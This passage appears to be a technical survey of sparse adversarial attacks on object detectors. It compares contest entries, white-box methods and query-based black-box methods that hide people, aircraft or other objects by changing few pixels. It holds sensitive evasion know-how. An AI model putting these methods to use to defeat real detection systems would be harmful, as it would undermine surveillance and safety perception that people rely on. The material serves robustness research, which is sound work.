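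Cilloni and colleagues say that their method confines changes to sensitive regions, but it is sometimes less selective than that because a sign step changes every pixel whose gradient isn't exactly zero. They don't report how many pixels change. The average size of the changes was about 10% lower than with the standard attacks, which they attribute to steps in different directions cancelling out. A reduction of that size is compatible with changes to nearly the whole image. Gradient Shielding, an earlier attack on classifiers that they discuss, is closer to pixel selection because it sets the gradient to zero in regions classed as insensitive.

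*Simplifying Adversarial Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Cilloni, Fleming and Walter, 2023) adds DETR to the three detectors in the first version. Its table compares five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with five steps of the focused attack on COCO, at L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.02 (about 25 and 5 intensity levels).

| Detector | Clean mAP | PGD, 0.1 | Focused, 0.1 | PGD, 0.02 | Focused, 0.02 |
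|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 34.5 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 2.0 |
| SSD300 | 24.4 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 7.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.9 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| DETR | 42.1 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 30.1 | 23.5 |

The focused attack did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Faster R-CNN at the lower limit, where a single focused step left an mAP of 12.2 and five steps left 18.1. Oddly, the attack did more damage to RetinaNet at the lower limit than at the higher one. Any perturbation allowed by the lower limit of 0.02 is also allowed by the higher limit of 0.1, so the search must have gone worse at the higher limit. The attack divides its limit equally among the steps, so the steps were five times as large at the higher limit and may have overshot.

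Filtering the scores cut the time for five steps from 468 to 167 milliseconds on SSD300, but by only about 10% on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Cilloni and colleagues report no transfer results, but they suggest that an attack on several detectors at once could include their method.

### Learning a weight for each pixel

AFOG, short for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient, gives each pixel a weight and adjusts the weights during the attack. Yahn and colleagues build the altered image from an attention map A and a perturbation P:

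x' = x + A ⊙ P

The result is then clipped to a limit of 8/255. A starts at 1 everywhere and P starts as random noise. In each of ten steps, the attack moves P by the sign of its gradient, and A by a scaled version of its own gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight at pixel k is

∂damage/∂A_k = P_k × ∂damage/∂x'_k

A pixel's weight therefore rises when the current change to that pixel helps the attack, and it rises fastest when the change is large and the detector is sensitive to that pixel. Suppose raising a pixel by one level adds 0.5 to the damage. If P currently raises the pixel by 6 levels, the gradient for its weight is 3. If P lowers it by 6 levels, the gradient is −3, and the weight falls until P changes direction. Extra weight has no effect on a pixel that has already reached the clipping limit.

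The map usually concentrates on the main objects first and spreads to their surroundings later. In one image, it gave high weights to part of the sky above a boat, which a mask around the boat would have excluded.

Yahn and colleagues used AFOG to attack 12 transformer detectors on COCO. It cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1 in 1.5 seconds per image, and cut the mAP of a detector with the large Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3 in 7.1 seconds. On EVA, which has more than a billion parameters, the attack took 54 seconds and cut mAP from 62.1 to 12.2. For every detector, the perturbations changed about 97% of the image's pixels, so AFOG concentrates the change without making it sparse. The tests ran the attack directly on each detector and didn't measure whether the perturbations transfer to others.

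The learned weights improved the results by 15.1% on average, and by 30.6% at most, compared with the same attack without them. These are relative differences in mAP under attack, so a 15% improvement on a score near 5 is less than one point. The weights also caused some failures. In one image, they were concentrated on a distant person, and the main subject remained detectable. In another, they missed a fire hydrant altogether.

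### Hard selection or soft weighting

Unlike a hard mask, a weight map like AFOG's doesn't limit the number of changed pixels, but it lets the attack correct a poor early estimate by raising a pixel's weight later. A fixed mask permanently excludes any pixel left out at the start. Attacks that rebuild their selection, such as SCA, can also add new pixels.

If an attacker only wants to degrade detection within an L-infinity limit, the objective appears to matter more than the learned weights. AFOG reduced the mAP of AlignDETR, another transformer detector, to 18.1. When Yahn and colleagues kept the learned weights but changed the loss to make all objects vanish, the mAP fell to 1.6.

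The encoder attack by Jayasundara and colleagues disrupts attention only at positions within predicted boxes, but its sign steps can change any pixel in the image. It does not weight pixels, but it outperformed AFOG with the same perturbation limit and number of steps, reducing the detector with the Swin-L backbone to 1.44 mAP.

An attacker who wants to change only a few pixels can still use a dense perturbation as a guide, as SCA does with DeepFool. Xie, Hu and colleagues attribute SCA's slowness to its DeepFool and linear-solver stages.

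## How few pixels are enough when the number is capped?

Sparse Category-wise Attack adds pixels until the detector fails or the attack runs out of rounds, so the number of changed pixels varies from image to image. A 2020 contest that drew 1,701 teams set a limit in advance, requiring entrants to hide the objects in a photograph by changing at most 2% of its pixels. A later method that built on the teams' work hid every object in a standard test set by changing about 0.3% of the pixels.

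### The rules of the 2020 contest

The Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection was one of two challenges in the 2020 CIKM AnalytiCup. *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2021) contains several of the entries. Entrants received about 1,000 COCO photographs, resized to 500 × 500 pixels. According to *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the four target detectors were YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, which entrants could attack white-box, and two others that the organisers kept secret.

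In *Fooling Object Detectors*, by Zhang, Wang and Ruan, an attack could change at most 2% of the pixels (5,000 out of 250,000), and the changed pixels could form at most ten connected regions. Pixels that touch at a side or a corner belong to the same region. There was no limit on how much each pixel changed, so an attack could turn a pixel from black to white.

For each image and detector, the score was

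(2 − R/5000) × (1 − min(B, B′)/B)

R is the number of changed pixels, and B and B′ are the numbers of boxes the detector reports on the clean and altered images, respectively. The final score was the sum of this value over all images and all four detectors, so the maximum was just under 8,000.

Suppose a detector reports ten boxes. An attack that removes all ten with 2,500 pixels scores 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. An attack that removes only eight, but with 500 pixels, scores 1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack removed every box. The rule also counts boxes regardless of what they contain, so relabelling an object doesn't raise the score, and a new false detection can cancel out a removal.

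### Why a limit on regions favours lines

The second limit requires the attacker to join the changed pixels into ten groups or fewer, rather than scattering 5,000 pixels over the image. The pixels used for joining count towards the 5,000.

A thin line joins two distant pixels with the fewest additional pixels. If the two are 40 columns and 30 rows apart, the line has 41 pixels including both ends, because diagonal steps count as connected. A solid rectangle with the two pixels at opposite corners has 1,271.

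Lines also reach more of the detector's features. *DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020) describes YOLOv4's feature map as 32 times coarser than the image, so each position on it corresponds to a cell of about 32 × 32 pixels. A 500 × 500 image has 256 such cells, including partial ones at the edges. A solid square of 70 × 70 pixels uses almost the whole budget and touches at most 16 cells. Ten one-pixel-wide horizontal lines across the image use exactly 5,000 pixels and can touch 160 cells.

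After looking at the other leading entries, Zhang, Wang and Ruan concluded that thin patches did more damage than blocky ones while using fewer pixels. They suggest much the same reason, but only as a conjecture.

### Blobs, grids and crosses

Their own entry, HNM-PGD, produced blocky patches. It builds its mask in four steps:

1. Average the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.
2. Keep the pixels whose average exceeds a threshold.
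3. Include a pixel if at least half of its neighbours are in the mask, and drop it otherwise.
4. If the mask still breaks either limit, raise the threshold and start again from step 2.

The third step removes isolated pixels, which keeps the number of regions down. It also erases thin lines, because a pixel in the middle of a straight line one pixel wide has only two of its eight neighbours in the mask. The attack then takes sign steps inside the finished mask. HNM-PGD came 17th.

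Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), in *Object Hider*, started with solid squares and then cut holes in them. To place the squares, they ran an attack with an L2 penalty on each of several detectors and combined the results by vote to find where the perturbations were strongest. Solid squares scored 1,507 on the two white-box detectors, where the maximum is just under 4,000. Turning the squares into grids raised the score to 2,400, and using squares of several sizes raised it to 3,071. Part of the gain probably came from more attempts, because the later scores combine results from several grid densities and sizes.

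In *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Bao assumed that the centre of an object should be fragile, because detectors learn to match boxes to objects partly by their centres. The attack draws a cross through the centre of each box and optimises the colours along it. On YOLOv4, it lowers the highest confidence in the image. This rarely worked on Faster R-CNN, so a second phase lowers the average confidence over all proposals instead. Bao found that thinner crosses worked better. The attack came fourth, with 1,610 points out of 2,000 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 out of 4,000 on the two secret detectors.

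Wu and colleagues, who came second, drew grids and asteroid-shaped patches inside the boxes. Their results show how success depends on the number of lines. An attack succeeds here only if it removes every box in the image.

| Pattern in each box | YOLOv4: success | YOLOv4: pixels changed | Faster R-CNN: success | Faster R-CNN: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 line each way | 75% | 0.45% | 15.3% | 0.55% |
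| 2 lines each way | 100% | 0.87% | 61.5% | 1.10% |
| 3 lines each way | 100% | 1.29% | 86.5% | 1.47% |
| 4 lines each way | 100% | 1.54% | 84.6% | 1.63% |
| Asteroid | 100% | 1.14% | 78.8% | 1.27% |

The success rates all fit multiples of 1/52, which suggests that this test used only 52 images. If so, the difference between three and four lines on Faster R-CNN is a single image.

Entrants gave different reasons why Faster R-CNN was harder to fool. Wu and colleagues point to its finer feature map, where each feature covers less of the image, and to its pooling of features over a whole proposal, which dilutes a local change. Bao points to its far larger number of proposals. In the contest, YOLOv4 also reported objects above a confidence of 0.5 and Faster R-CNN above 0.3, so an attack had to push Faster R-CNN's scores lower.

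### The winning entry

*Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020) adds a loss for YOLOv4 to one for Faster R-CNN and selects the 10 to 35 pixels with the largest gradients. It then draws a line from each to the nearest other selected pixel and changes all the pixels on those lines.

It then computes a new gradient from the altered image and selects again, up to about ten times. An attack affects some objects early and others only later, so a single selection at the start would give most of the pixels to the objects that respond first.

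The attack scored just over 2,500 using only YOLOv4's gradients, just over 2,600 using only Faster R-CNN's, and about 3,560 using both. A final adjustment raised the score to 3,761. The attack now selected fewer points and left out long connecting lines for images where it had needed few pixels, and selected more points and allowed longer lines for harder images.

| Entry | Place | Shape of the mask | Two white-box detectors (max. 4,000) | All four (max. 8,000) |
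|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and Huang | 1 | Strong pixels joined by lines | not reported | 3,761 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | Grids and asteroids | 2,999 | not reported |
| Bao | 4 | Crosses | 2,784 | 3,140 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 | Squares cut into grids | 3,071 | not reported |
| Zhang, Wang and Ruan | 17 | Blobs | not reported | 2,415 |

Zhao and colleagues scored higher than Bao on the white-box detectors but ranked lower overall, probably because they did worse on the secret detectors. Even the winner got less than half of the available points.

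### Removing useless pixels during the attack

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPAttack*, used the contest's task and data but made pixel removal part of the attack. RPAttack targets YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN together:

1. Change any pixels inside the boxes until neither detector reports an object, and add up the gradients along the way.
2. Return to the clean image, divide the boxes into square cells, and choose the five cells with the largest total gradient. Draw a grid in each.
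3. Attack the pixels on the grid lines with sign steps. If objects remain, add a patch every 100 steps where the current gradient is strongest.
4. Once the number of boxes has stopped falling, undo every change smaller than a third of the average change, and continue the attack with the pixels that are left.
5. At the end, restore any other pixels that make no difference to the result.

Pruning pixels during the attack leaves time to adjust the remaining ones to compensate. If the attack removed the same pixels only at the end, the detector could find some objects again. Each remaining pixel may still take any colour.

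Without the limit of ten regions, Huang and colleagues' attack hid every object in the VOC 2007 test set from both detectors by changing an average of 0.45% of pixels, or 0.32% after the final step. On a 500 × 375 photograph, 0.32% is 600 pixels. On the contest's images, also without the limit, the attack hid 99.9% of objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN by changing 0.42% of pixels.

With the number of pixels capped, RPAttack averaged 3.149 points per image on the two white-box detectors. Huang and colleagues compare this with 2.999 for DPAttack and 2.760 for Object Hider. But Zhao and colleagues report 3,071 contest points for Object Hider, or about 3.07 per image, which makes RPAttack's lead over it smaller than in that comparison.

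In a smaller test on VOC images with sheep, limiting the number of regions nearly doubled the number of pixels changed. The full attack hid every object by changing about 0.33% of pixels when they could lie anywhere. With at most ten regions, it changed about 0.62% and still missed 0.3% of the objects on YOLOv4 and 1.6% on Faster R-CNN.

The same test compares ways of choosing the initial positions. These attacks used the full 2% without pruning. The table gives the share of boxes they removed.

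| Initial positions | YOLOv4, no region limit | Faster R-CNN, no region limit | YOLOv4, ten regions | Faster R-CNN, ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 60.4% |
| Box centres | 98.0% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| Strongest gradients | 94.3% | 89.2% | 98.9% | 95.0% |

When the pixels could lie anywhere, random positions did about as well as carefully chosen ones. Position mattered much more when the pixels had to form patches, probably because a badly placed patch wastes hundreds of pixels. For patches, box centres worked better than random positions, as Bao assumed, but positions chosen using the gradient worked even better on Faster R-CNN.

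### Starting from the object's outline

Crosses and grids don't depend on what the object looks like. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) instead change pixels along the object's outline and, for people, along the boundaries between body parts. They expected detectors to rely on these edges to tell an object from its background.

To check this, they attacked small areas inside, outside and on the outline of objects in 500 images, changing the same number of pixels each time. The outline had the most influence on all nine detectors, but the difference from the inside was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the outline scored 14.9 on DETR, the inside 12.0 and the outside 9.4. On YOLOv3, the outline and the inside were almost equal, at 31.1 and 30.7.

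The attack gets the outline from a segmentation network, existing labels or a person drawing it by hand. The fixed version then optimises only the colours along the outline. If that fails, a second version samples scattered pixels around the outline and tries again. Both versions let a pixel take any valid colour.

In the main test, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to hide 1,000 people in COCO images from detectors. Each method could change up to 5% of the object's area. The table gives the percentage of people each detector still found, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

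| Pixels changed | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN with Swin-T | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| One square patch | 11.5 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 94.5 | 67.1 |
| Four square patches | 17.0 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 46.2 |
| Grid, 2 lines each way | 0.2 | 28.3 | 41.0 | 75.3 | 7.8 |
| Strips along the body | 0.8 | 16.8 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| Fixed outline | 0.7 | 9.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
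| Scattered (Carlini–Wagner L0) | 0.6 | 13.1 | 29.4 | 46.6 | 1.8 |
| Scattered (PGD0) | 0.3 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 3.1 |
| Outline, then sampled pixels | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

Shape made little difference on YOLOv3 once the attack used lines, but it mattered a great deal on DETR, where a square patch hid almost none of the people and the outline hid about three-quarters of them. The fixed outline also did nearly as well as PGD0, which can choose pixels anywhere in the image. A well-chosen connected shape can therefore recover most of the effectiveness an attacker loses by giving up scattered pixels.

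The last row combines two attempts, because the sampled version ran only where the fixed outline had failed. Some of its lead over the other scattered attacks may come from the second attempt rather than from the outline.

For other kinds of object, the outlines were less detailed because they had no boundaries between parts, and their advantage over the grid was smaller on the convolutional detectors. Faster R-CNN still detected 9.4% of objects with the outline and 12.1% with the grid. On YOLOv3 the grid did better, with 1.0% of objects still detected, against 2.9% with the outline. The outline kept a clear lead on DETR, with 18.8% still detected, against 45.0% with the grid.

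The lower threshold in the contest can't have been the only reason Faster R-CNN was harder to fool there. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both detectors, and Faster R-CNN still detected 85.0% of people with the square patch, compared with 11.5% for YOLOv3.

Among the transformer detectors, DETR resisted best and Deformable DETR worst. The researchers suggest that different training losses and DETR's wider attention caused this gap. Features from the rest of the image may help DETR find a person whose outline has changed.

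Outlines also transferred better than patches. In this test, the attacks could change around 15% of the object's area and were built on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and SSD512 together. The fixed outline lowered the detection rate of 15 other detectors by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 4 for a square patch. With the outline, those detectors still found 72% of the objects.

### Percentages of the image and of the object

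The contest's 2% is a share of the image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give shares of the object, including the 2% in their best-known example, where changes to a woman's outline hide her from DETR. The conversion is

share of image = share of object × (object's area / image's area)

Suppose a person covers 30,000 pixels of a 640 × 480 photograph, or 9.8% of the image. Two percent of the person is 600 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. The cap of 5% of the person allows 1,500 pixels, or 0.49% of the image. The contest's cap would allow 6,144 pixels in this photograph, or 2% of the image, which is enough to change a fifth of the person.

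The comparison also depends on the number of objects, because RPAttack changes 0.32% of the image to hide every object in it, whereas the outline attack hides only one. If the objects together cover half of an image, 0.32% of the image is only 0.64% of their area, so RPAttack may be the sparser attack. The papers tested different images and mostly different detectors, so their percentages don't show which attack is sparser.

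### Caps in more recent tests

None of the detectors in these white-box tests is newer than 2022, so the results don't show how many pixels it takes to hide objects from a detector such as YOLO26.

In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) tested patches of limited size, though again on older detectors. An attack succeeded if it lowered the score of the most confident class by at least 0.25 and brought it to 0.10 or less. With a square patch fixed at 3.70% of the image, the attack succeeded on 66.2% of images for Faster R-CNN, 48.2% for YOLOv5 and 36.0% for YOLOS, a transformer detector.

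In another test, the patch started small and grew only when the attack stopped making progress. The success rate rose to 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, with a median patch covering 0.92% of the image. It rose to 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, but the median patch covered 8.32% of the image. Faster R-CNN was the easiest target, the reverse of the 2020 results. This attack had no access to gradients and needed to suppress only one class, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

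Attacks that scatter their changes need far fewer pixels than these patches. *Out-of-the-box* reports that Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, removed 76.9% of YOLOv11's detections while changing at most 0.5% of the image's pixels. Like the contest entries, it could change each pixel drastically, so the low pixel count didn't make the changes hard to see.

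## What does restriction gain and cost an attacker who can only query the detector?

Searching fewer pixels can save a black-box attacker queries, but the search may leave out the pixels that would have worked. A white-box attacker can compute how a detector's score responds to every colour value in an image with one backward pass through the network, whereas a black-box attacker has to change the image and run the detector again. A 640 × 640 image has about 1.2 million colour values, so testing them one at a time would take about 1.2 million queries. Researchers usually allow a few thousand per image.

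### Random search in a smaller space

Suppose the attacker adds a small random perturbation and keeps it if the detection score falls. If the score is linear, with gradient g over n colour values, a random step of length 1 typically changes it by about ‖g‖₂/√n. If the attacker changes only the k values in a set S, the typical change is ‖g_S‖₂/√k. Restricting the search therefore makes each query more productive when

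‖g_S‖₂² / ‖g‖₂² > k / n

Restriction helps only if the chosen pixels hold a larger share of the squared gradient than of the image. If a box covers 5% of the image and holds 81% of the squared gradient, a random step inside it changes the score about √(0.81/0.05) ≈ 4 times as much as a step over the whole image. If the box held only 1% of the squared gradient, a step inside it would have less than half the effect of a step over the whole image.

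Restricting an attack to fewer pixels can't lower the minimum L2 perturbation it needs, and restricting it to this box raises that minimum by about 11%. But an attacker with a few thousand queries rarely gets close to the minimum, so faster progress may matter more than this increase.

Random search can also save queries by changing many pixels together. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, present an attack on classifiers that changes one square block at a time. Its L-infinity version works as follows:

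1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel up or down by the full limit.
2. Choose a square at a random position and give each colour channel in it a single shift, up or down.
3. Run the model, and keep the change if it improves the objective.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The squares can go anywhere, and the stripes already change almost every pixel.

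*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search to choose individual pixels. The attack keeps a set of k pixels and gives each a colour whose channels are all either fully on or fully off. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for others, gives the new ones random colours, and keeps the swap if it helps. By changing 150 of the 50,176 pixels in an image, it fooled one classifier every time, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. CornerSearch, an earlier black-box attack, needs eight queries per pixel for its opening phase, or about 400,000 for an image of this size.

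### Narrowing the search to the detector's boxes

A detector's output shows the attacker roughly where the objects are. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, use this in an attack that needs only the final boxes and the score of each box's top label. They had noticed that white-box perturbations concentrate on objects' outlines and key points, and that Square Attack's changes gradually gather around objects when it attacks a detector.

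The PRFA attack uses the predicted boxes to find areas likely to contain objects, then places squares at random positions in those areas. It reverses the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, which leaves two rectangles with opposite signs. This should stop the detector from replacing a suppressed box with another one nearby. Early in the search, the attack tests four positions in a single query.

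Liang and colleagues added these features one at a time in a test on Faster R-CNN with 100 COCO images. They allowed 4,000 queries per image and changes of up to about 13 intensity levels.

| Version | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 52 | |
| Squares anywhere | 28 | 3,787 |
| Squares in object areas | 26 | 3,667 |
| Object areas, with sign flips | 24 | 3,342 |
| Object areas, several squares at once | 22 | 3,513 |
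| Full attack | 21 | 3,331 |

Restricting the search lowered mAP by only two points and took 120 fewer queries. The benefit came mostly from medium-sized objects, for which mAP fell from 38 to 30. For large objects, mAP rose from 32 to 33, perhaps because their boxes cover so much of the image that the restriction excludes little.

The full attack also did better than Square Attack on two other detectors, but only by one and three points. On a fourth, FCOS, it did slightly worse, leaving an mAP of 23 compared with Square Attack's 21. NES, which estimates gradients from random perturbations, only lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 51 to 49 in 4,000 queries.

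*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li et al., 2022) later dropped the fixed search area because a poorly guessed area could exclude useful pixels. Its attack, GARSDC, is a genetic algorithm that samples patches from the whole image. On six detectors, it left mAP an average of 12 points lower than PRFA did and used 980 fewer queries.

Much of that advantage comes from starting GARSDC with perturbations built on other detectors. On GFL, a one-stage detector, PRFA's result improved from 31 to 21 mAP when it began with such a perturbation. A simpler version of GARSDC, with random patches and the same start, reached 20. On YOLOX, PRFA with this start reached 31 and the simpler GARSDC reached 29. A genetic search that changed the whole image at once did worse, at 25 on GFL and 42 on YOLOX.

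These results suggest that changing a small block at each step matters more than limiting where the blocks can go. The comparison isn't perfect, because GARSDC also uses the predicted boxes to discard patches that have no connection with any of them.

### Three attacks limited to sufficient pixels

*Out-of-the-box* tests the effect of restriction more directly. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS first on the whole image and then only on a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is enough to produce the detection when the rest of the image is masked. Each attack had up to 3,500 iterations. Square Attack and PRFA had an L2 limit equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 4 intensity levels over the whole image. Sparse-RS could change 0.5% of the pixels to any colour.

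The table gives success rates on YOLOv11 for COCO images in which the detector reported exactly one object.

| Goal and search area | Square Attack | PRFA | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, whole image | 27.7% | 17.7% | 76.9% |
| Remove, sufficient pixels | 24.0% | 11.2% | 64.1% |
| Relabel, whole image | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Relabel, sufficient pixels | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Add an object, whole image | 79.2% | 55.6% | 88.2% |
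| Add an object, sufficient pixels | 70.4% | 56.4% | 73.7% |

Restriction lowered success in seven of the nine comparisons and raised it very slightly in the other two, both with PRFA. In return, the attacks altered the image much less. For removals, the share of pixels that Square Attack changed fell from 98.7% to 7.2%. Sparse-RS changed 0.5% of the pixels either way, but its average LPIPS fell from 0.241 to 0.065. PRFA's LPIPS fell from 0.116 to 0.010.

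Without this restriction, PRFA changed about 99% of the pixels when it relabelled or added objects, even though it aims its search at objects. Aiming the search at objects therefore doesn't necessarily confine the changes to them. PRFA may start from a pattern that covers the whole image, as Square Attack does.

Sparse-RS gives the clearest evidence that position matters, because its restricted and unrestricted versions could change the same number of pixels and choose any colour. The restricted version removed 12.8 percentage points fewer detections, so some of the pixels it couldn't change must have been useful to the attack. The detector may still have found some objects from another sufficient set of pixels.

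Restriction affected the other two attacks differently. When Square Attack added objects, its averages imply a typical change of about 4 levels per colour value over the whole image and 15 within the sufficient pixels, so the L2 length stayed nearly the same in a much smaller area. PRFA's changes stayed at about 4 levels, so their L2 length fell as the area shrank. This may be why PRFA lost more than a third of its removals, while Square Attack lost about 13%.

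Relabelling successes fell the most, by about three-quarters for Square Attack. A sufficient set contains pixels that support the current label, so it may leave out pixels that could support a different one.

Restriction also lowered success on RT-DETR. Square Attack's success rate fell from 8.1% to 4.7% for removals, from 2.5% to 0.2% for relabellings and from 93.9% to 88.1% for additions. Sparse-RS's fell less, from 18.0% to 17.1% for removals and from 95.8% to 91.2% for additions.

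The main tests exclude images with several detections, which were much harder to attack. In a smaller test on YOLOv11 with 200 such images, Sparse-RS removed 13.0% of detections without restriction and 13.1% with it, while Square Attack removed 4.4% and 4.2%. PRFA's success at adding objects rose from 5.4% to 11.5% with restriction. Restriction lowered success much less here than in the main tests, but most attacks failed with or without it.

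All these attacks use confidence scores. BlackCAtt can also work with only boxes and labels, by adding noise to high-ranking pixels in the sufficient set. One version centres soft, round spots of noise on the highest-ranking points. With LPIPS limited to 0.05, BlackCAtt's variants removed 28% to 33% of YOLOv11's detections, compared with 0.3% for uniform noise and 10% for noise in a band around the box. The baselines don't adjust their noise to the image in the same way, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting the sufficient pixels.

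### The cost of finding the pixels

Finding the sufficient pixels takes about 2,125 queries per image, which the reported averages leave out. For removals on YOLOv11, Sparse-RS averaged 432 queries when searching the whole image and 268 when restricted to the sufficient pixels. Including the queries used to find those pixels raises the second figure to about 2,390.

The averages also seem to exclude failed attacks. Square Attack failed to remove 72% of detections, but its average was only 274 queries. If each failure had counted as 3,500 queries, the average would have been more than 2,500. Restriction may therefore appear to save queries partly because restricted attacks succeed only on the easier images.

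Suppose each iteration takes one query and every failed attack uses all 3,500. The average cost of a Sparse-RS removal attempt is then

- whole image: 0.769 × 432 + 0.231 × 3,500 ≈ 1,140 queries
- sufficient pixels: 0.641 × 268 + 0.359 × 3,500 ≈ 1,430 queries
- sufficient pixels, including the cost of finding them: about 3,550 queries.

On these assumptions, restriction costs more even before the attacker pays to find the pixels, because more attacks run to the limit.

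The attacker can reuse the same set of pixels for all three goals, but this still saves fewer queries than it takes to find the set. By the reported averages, restriction saves Sparse-RS about 380 queries in total over the three goals, and saves Square Attack at most about 1,090. Restriction makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change few pixels or plans many attacks on the same photograph.

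An attacker could also use a different detector to find the important area without querying the target. Liang and colleagues considered using object outlines or key points from other detectors for PRFA. They note that this guidance works better when the two detectors are of the same type, but their reported results use only the target's own output.

### Colour patches on aircraft

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hides aircraft in overhead images by placing four small single-colour squares on each one. Choosing one colour per square leaves far fewer values to search than choosing a colour for every pixel. The attack uses differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence.

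The unguided version can place the squares anywhere in an aircraft's box. The researchers compared it with two guided versions:

- **Key regions.** The attack slides a window over the box and tries several colours at each position. It finds the region where they lower the detector's confidence most, colours it in, and repeats the process to find the next region.
- **Common features.** The attack combines the key regions of many similar aircraft into one map. Three squares must stay in the map's strongest regions, while the fourth can go anywhere in the box.

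The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed.

| Aircraft and search | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 407 aircraft, unguided | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| All 407 aircraft, key regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
| 306 twin-engine jets, unguided | 72.2% | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| 306 twin-engine jets, key regions | 78.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 306 twin-engine jets, common features | 77.1% | 75.2% | 99.3% |

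Restricting the search to key regions helped against both YOLO detectors but hid 28 fewer aircraft from Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues think this is because a black-box attacker can't see Faster R-CNN's proposals, so the detector's final scores are a less reliable guide to the important regions. Another possible reason is that the method chooses regions one at a time, while the attack needs four squares that work well together. The unguided search already found good combinations for 95% of the aircraft.

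Finding key regions separately for each aircraft takes many queries. For example, 50 window positions, 8 colours and 4 regions would require 1,600 queries before the main search began. The common-feature version avoids these queries once the map exists, and Guo and colleagues found that it needed far fewer queries than the key-region version.

However, the researchers appear to have built the map from the same 306 jets on which they tested it. The results therefore don't show how well the map works on new aircraft, and building it still requires queries. Its gain on Faster R-CNN is also only six aircraft, and Guo and colleagues report that results vary between runs.

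### Why a guide can help or hurt

In the aircraft tests, restricting the search to key regions helped when the unrestricted search missed nearly 30% of its targets and hurt when it missed only 5%. A search that often fails has more to gain from guidance, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Square Attack removed only 27.7% of YOLOv11's detections without restriction and still did worse with it.

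ColorFD chooses pixels by testing which changes to the full image lower the detector's confidence, which is close to what the attacker needs to know. A sufficient set comes from tests on masked images, so it is a less direct guide to which changes will remove a detection from the full image.

A guide that only makes some positions more likely carries less risk. The patch attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues learns which positions work, and also considers each position's distance from an object and how varied the texture is there. Removing the distance and texture information changed the success rate by at most about two percentage points on the three detectors, but on Faster R-CNN the median number of queries rose from 177 to 353.

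Making the patch itself smaller had a much larger effect. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues reduced a fixed patch from 14.8% to 3.7% of the image, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points on YOLOv5, 13 on Faster R-CNN and 19 on YOLOS. The smaller patch has a quarter as many pixels to optimise, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries if the attack has to find a much better pattern for them. The reported median query count in this test more than tripled on YOLOv5, rose almost sixfold on YOLOS and stayed the same on Faster R-CNN.

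## Is the perturbation with the fewest pixels also the smallest or least visible?

An attack that changes fewer pixels usually has to change each of them more, which can make the perturbation larger by L2, L-infinity or LPIPS. RPAttack, for example, hid every object in a test set by changing about 0.3% of the pixels, but it could give those pixels any colour. A viewer may notice a few hundred such pixels more easily than a faint change to the whole image.

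### Fewer pixels need larger changes

If several pixels have the same influence on a detection score, and the score must fall by a fixed amount, then using half as many pixels means changing each one twice as much. This doubles the L-infinity norm and raises the L2 norm by a factor of √2. Real pixels differ in influence, so dropping the weakest half increases both norms by less.

In *AutoAdversary*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off on image classifiers. Their attack optimises the perturbation while training a second network to produce the mask, and it limits how far each colour value can move. It succeeded on every image in four tests, which used 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10 and 299 × 299 photographs from ImageNet.

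| Images | Limit per colour value | Colour values changed | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 320 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 131 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 12,855 | 1.69 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 5,592 | 2.22 |

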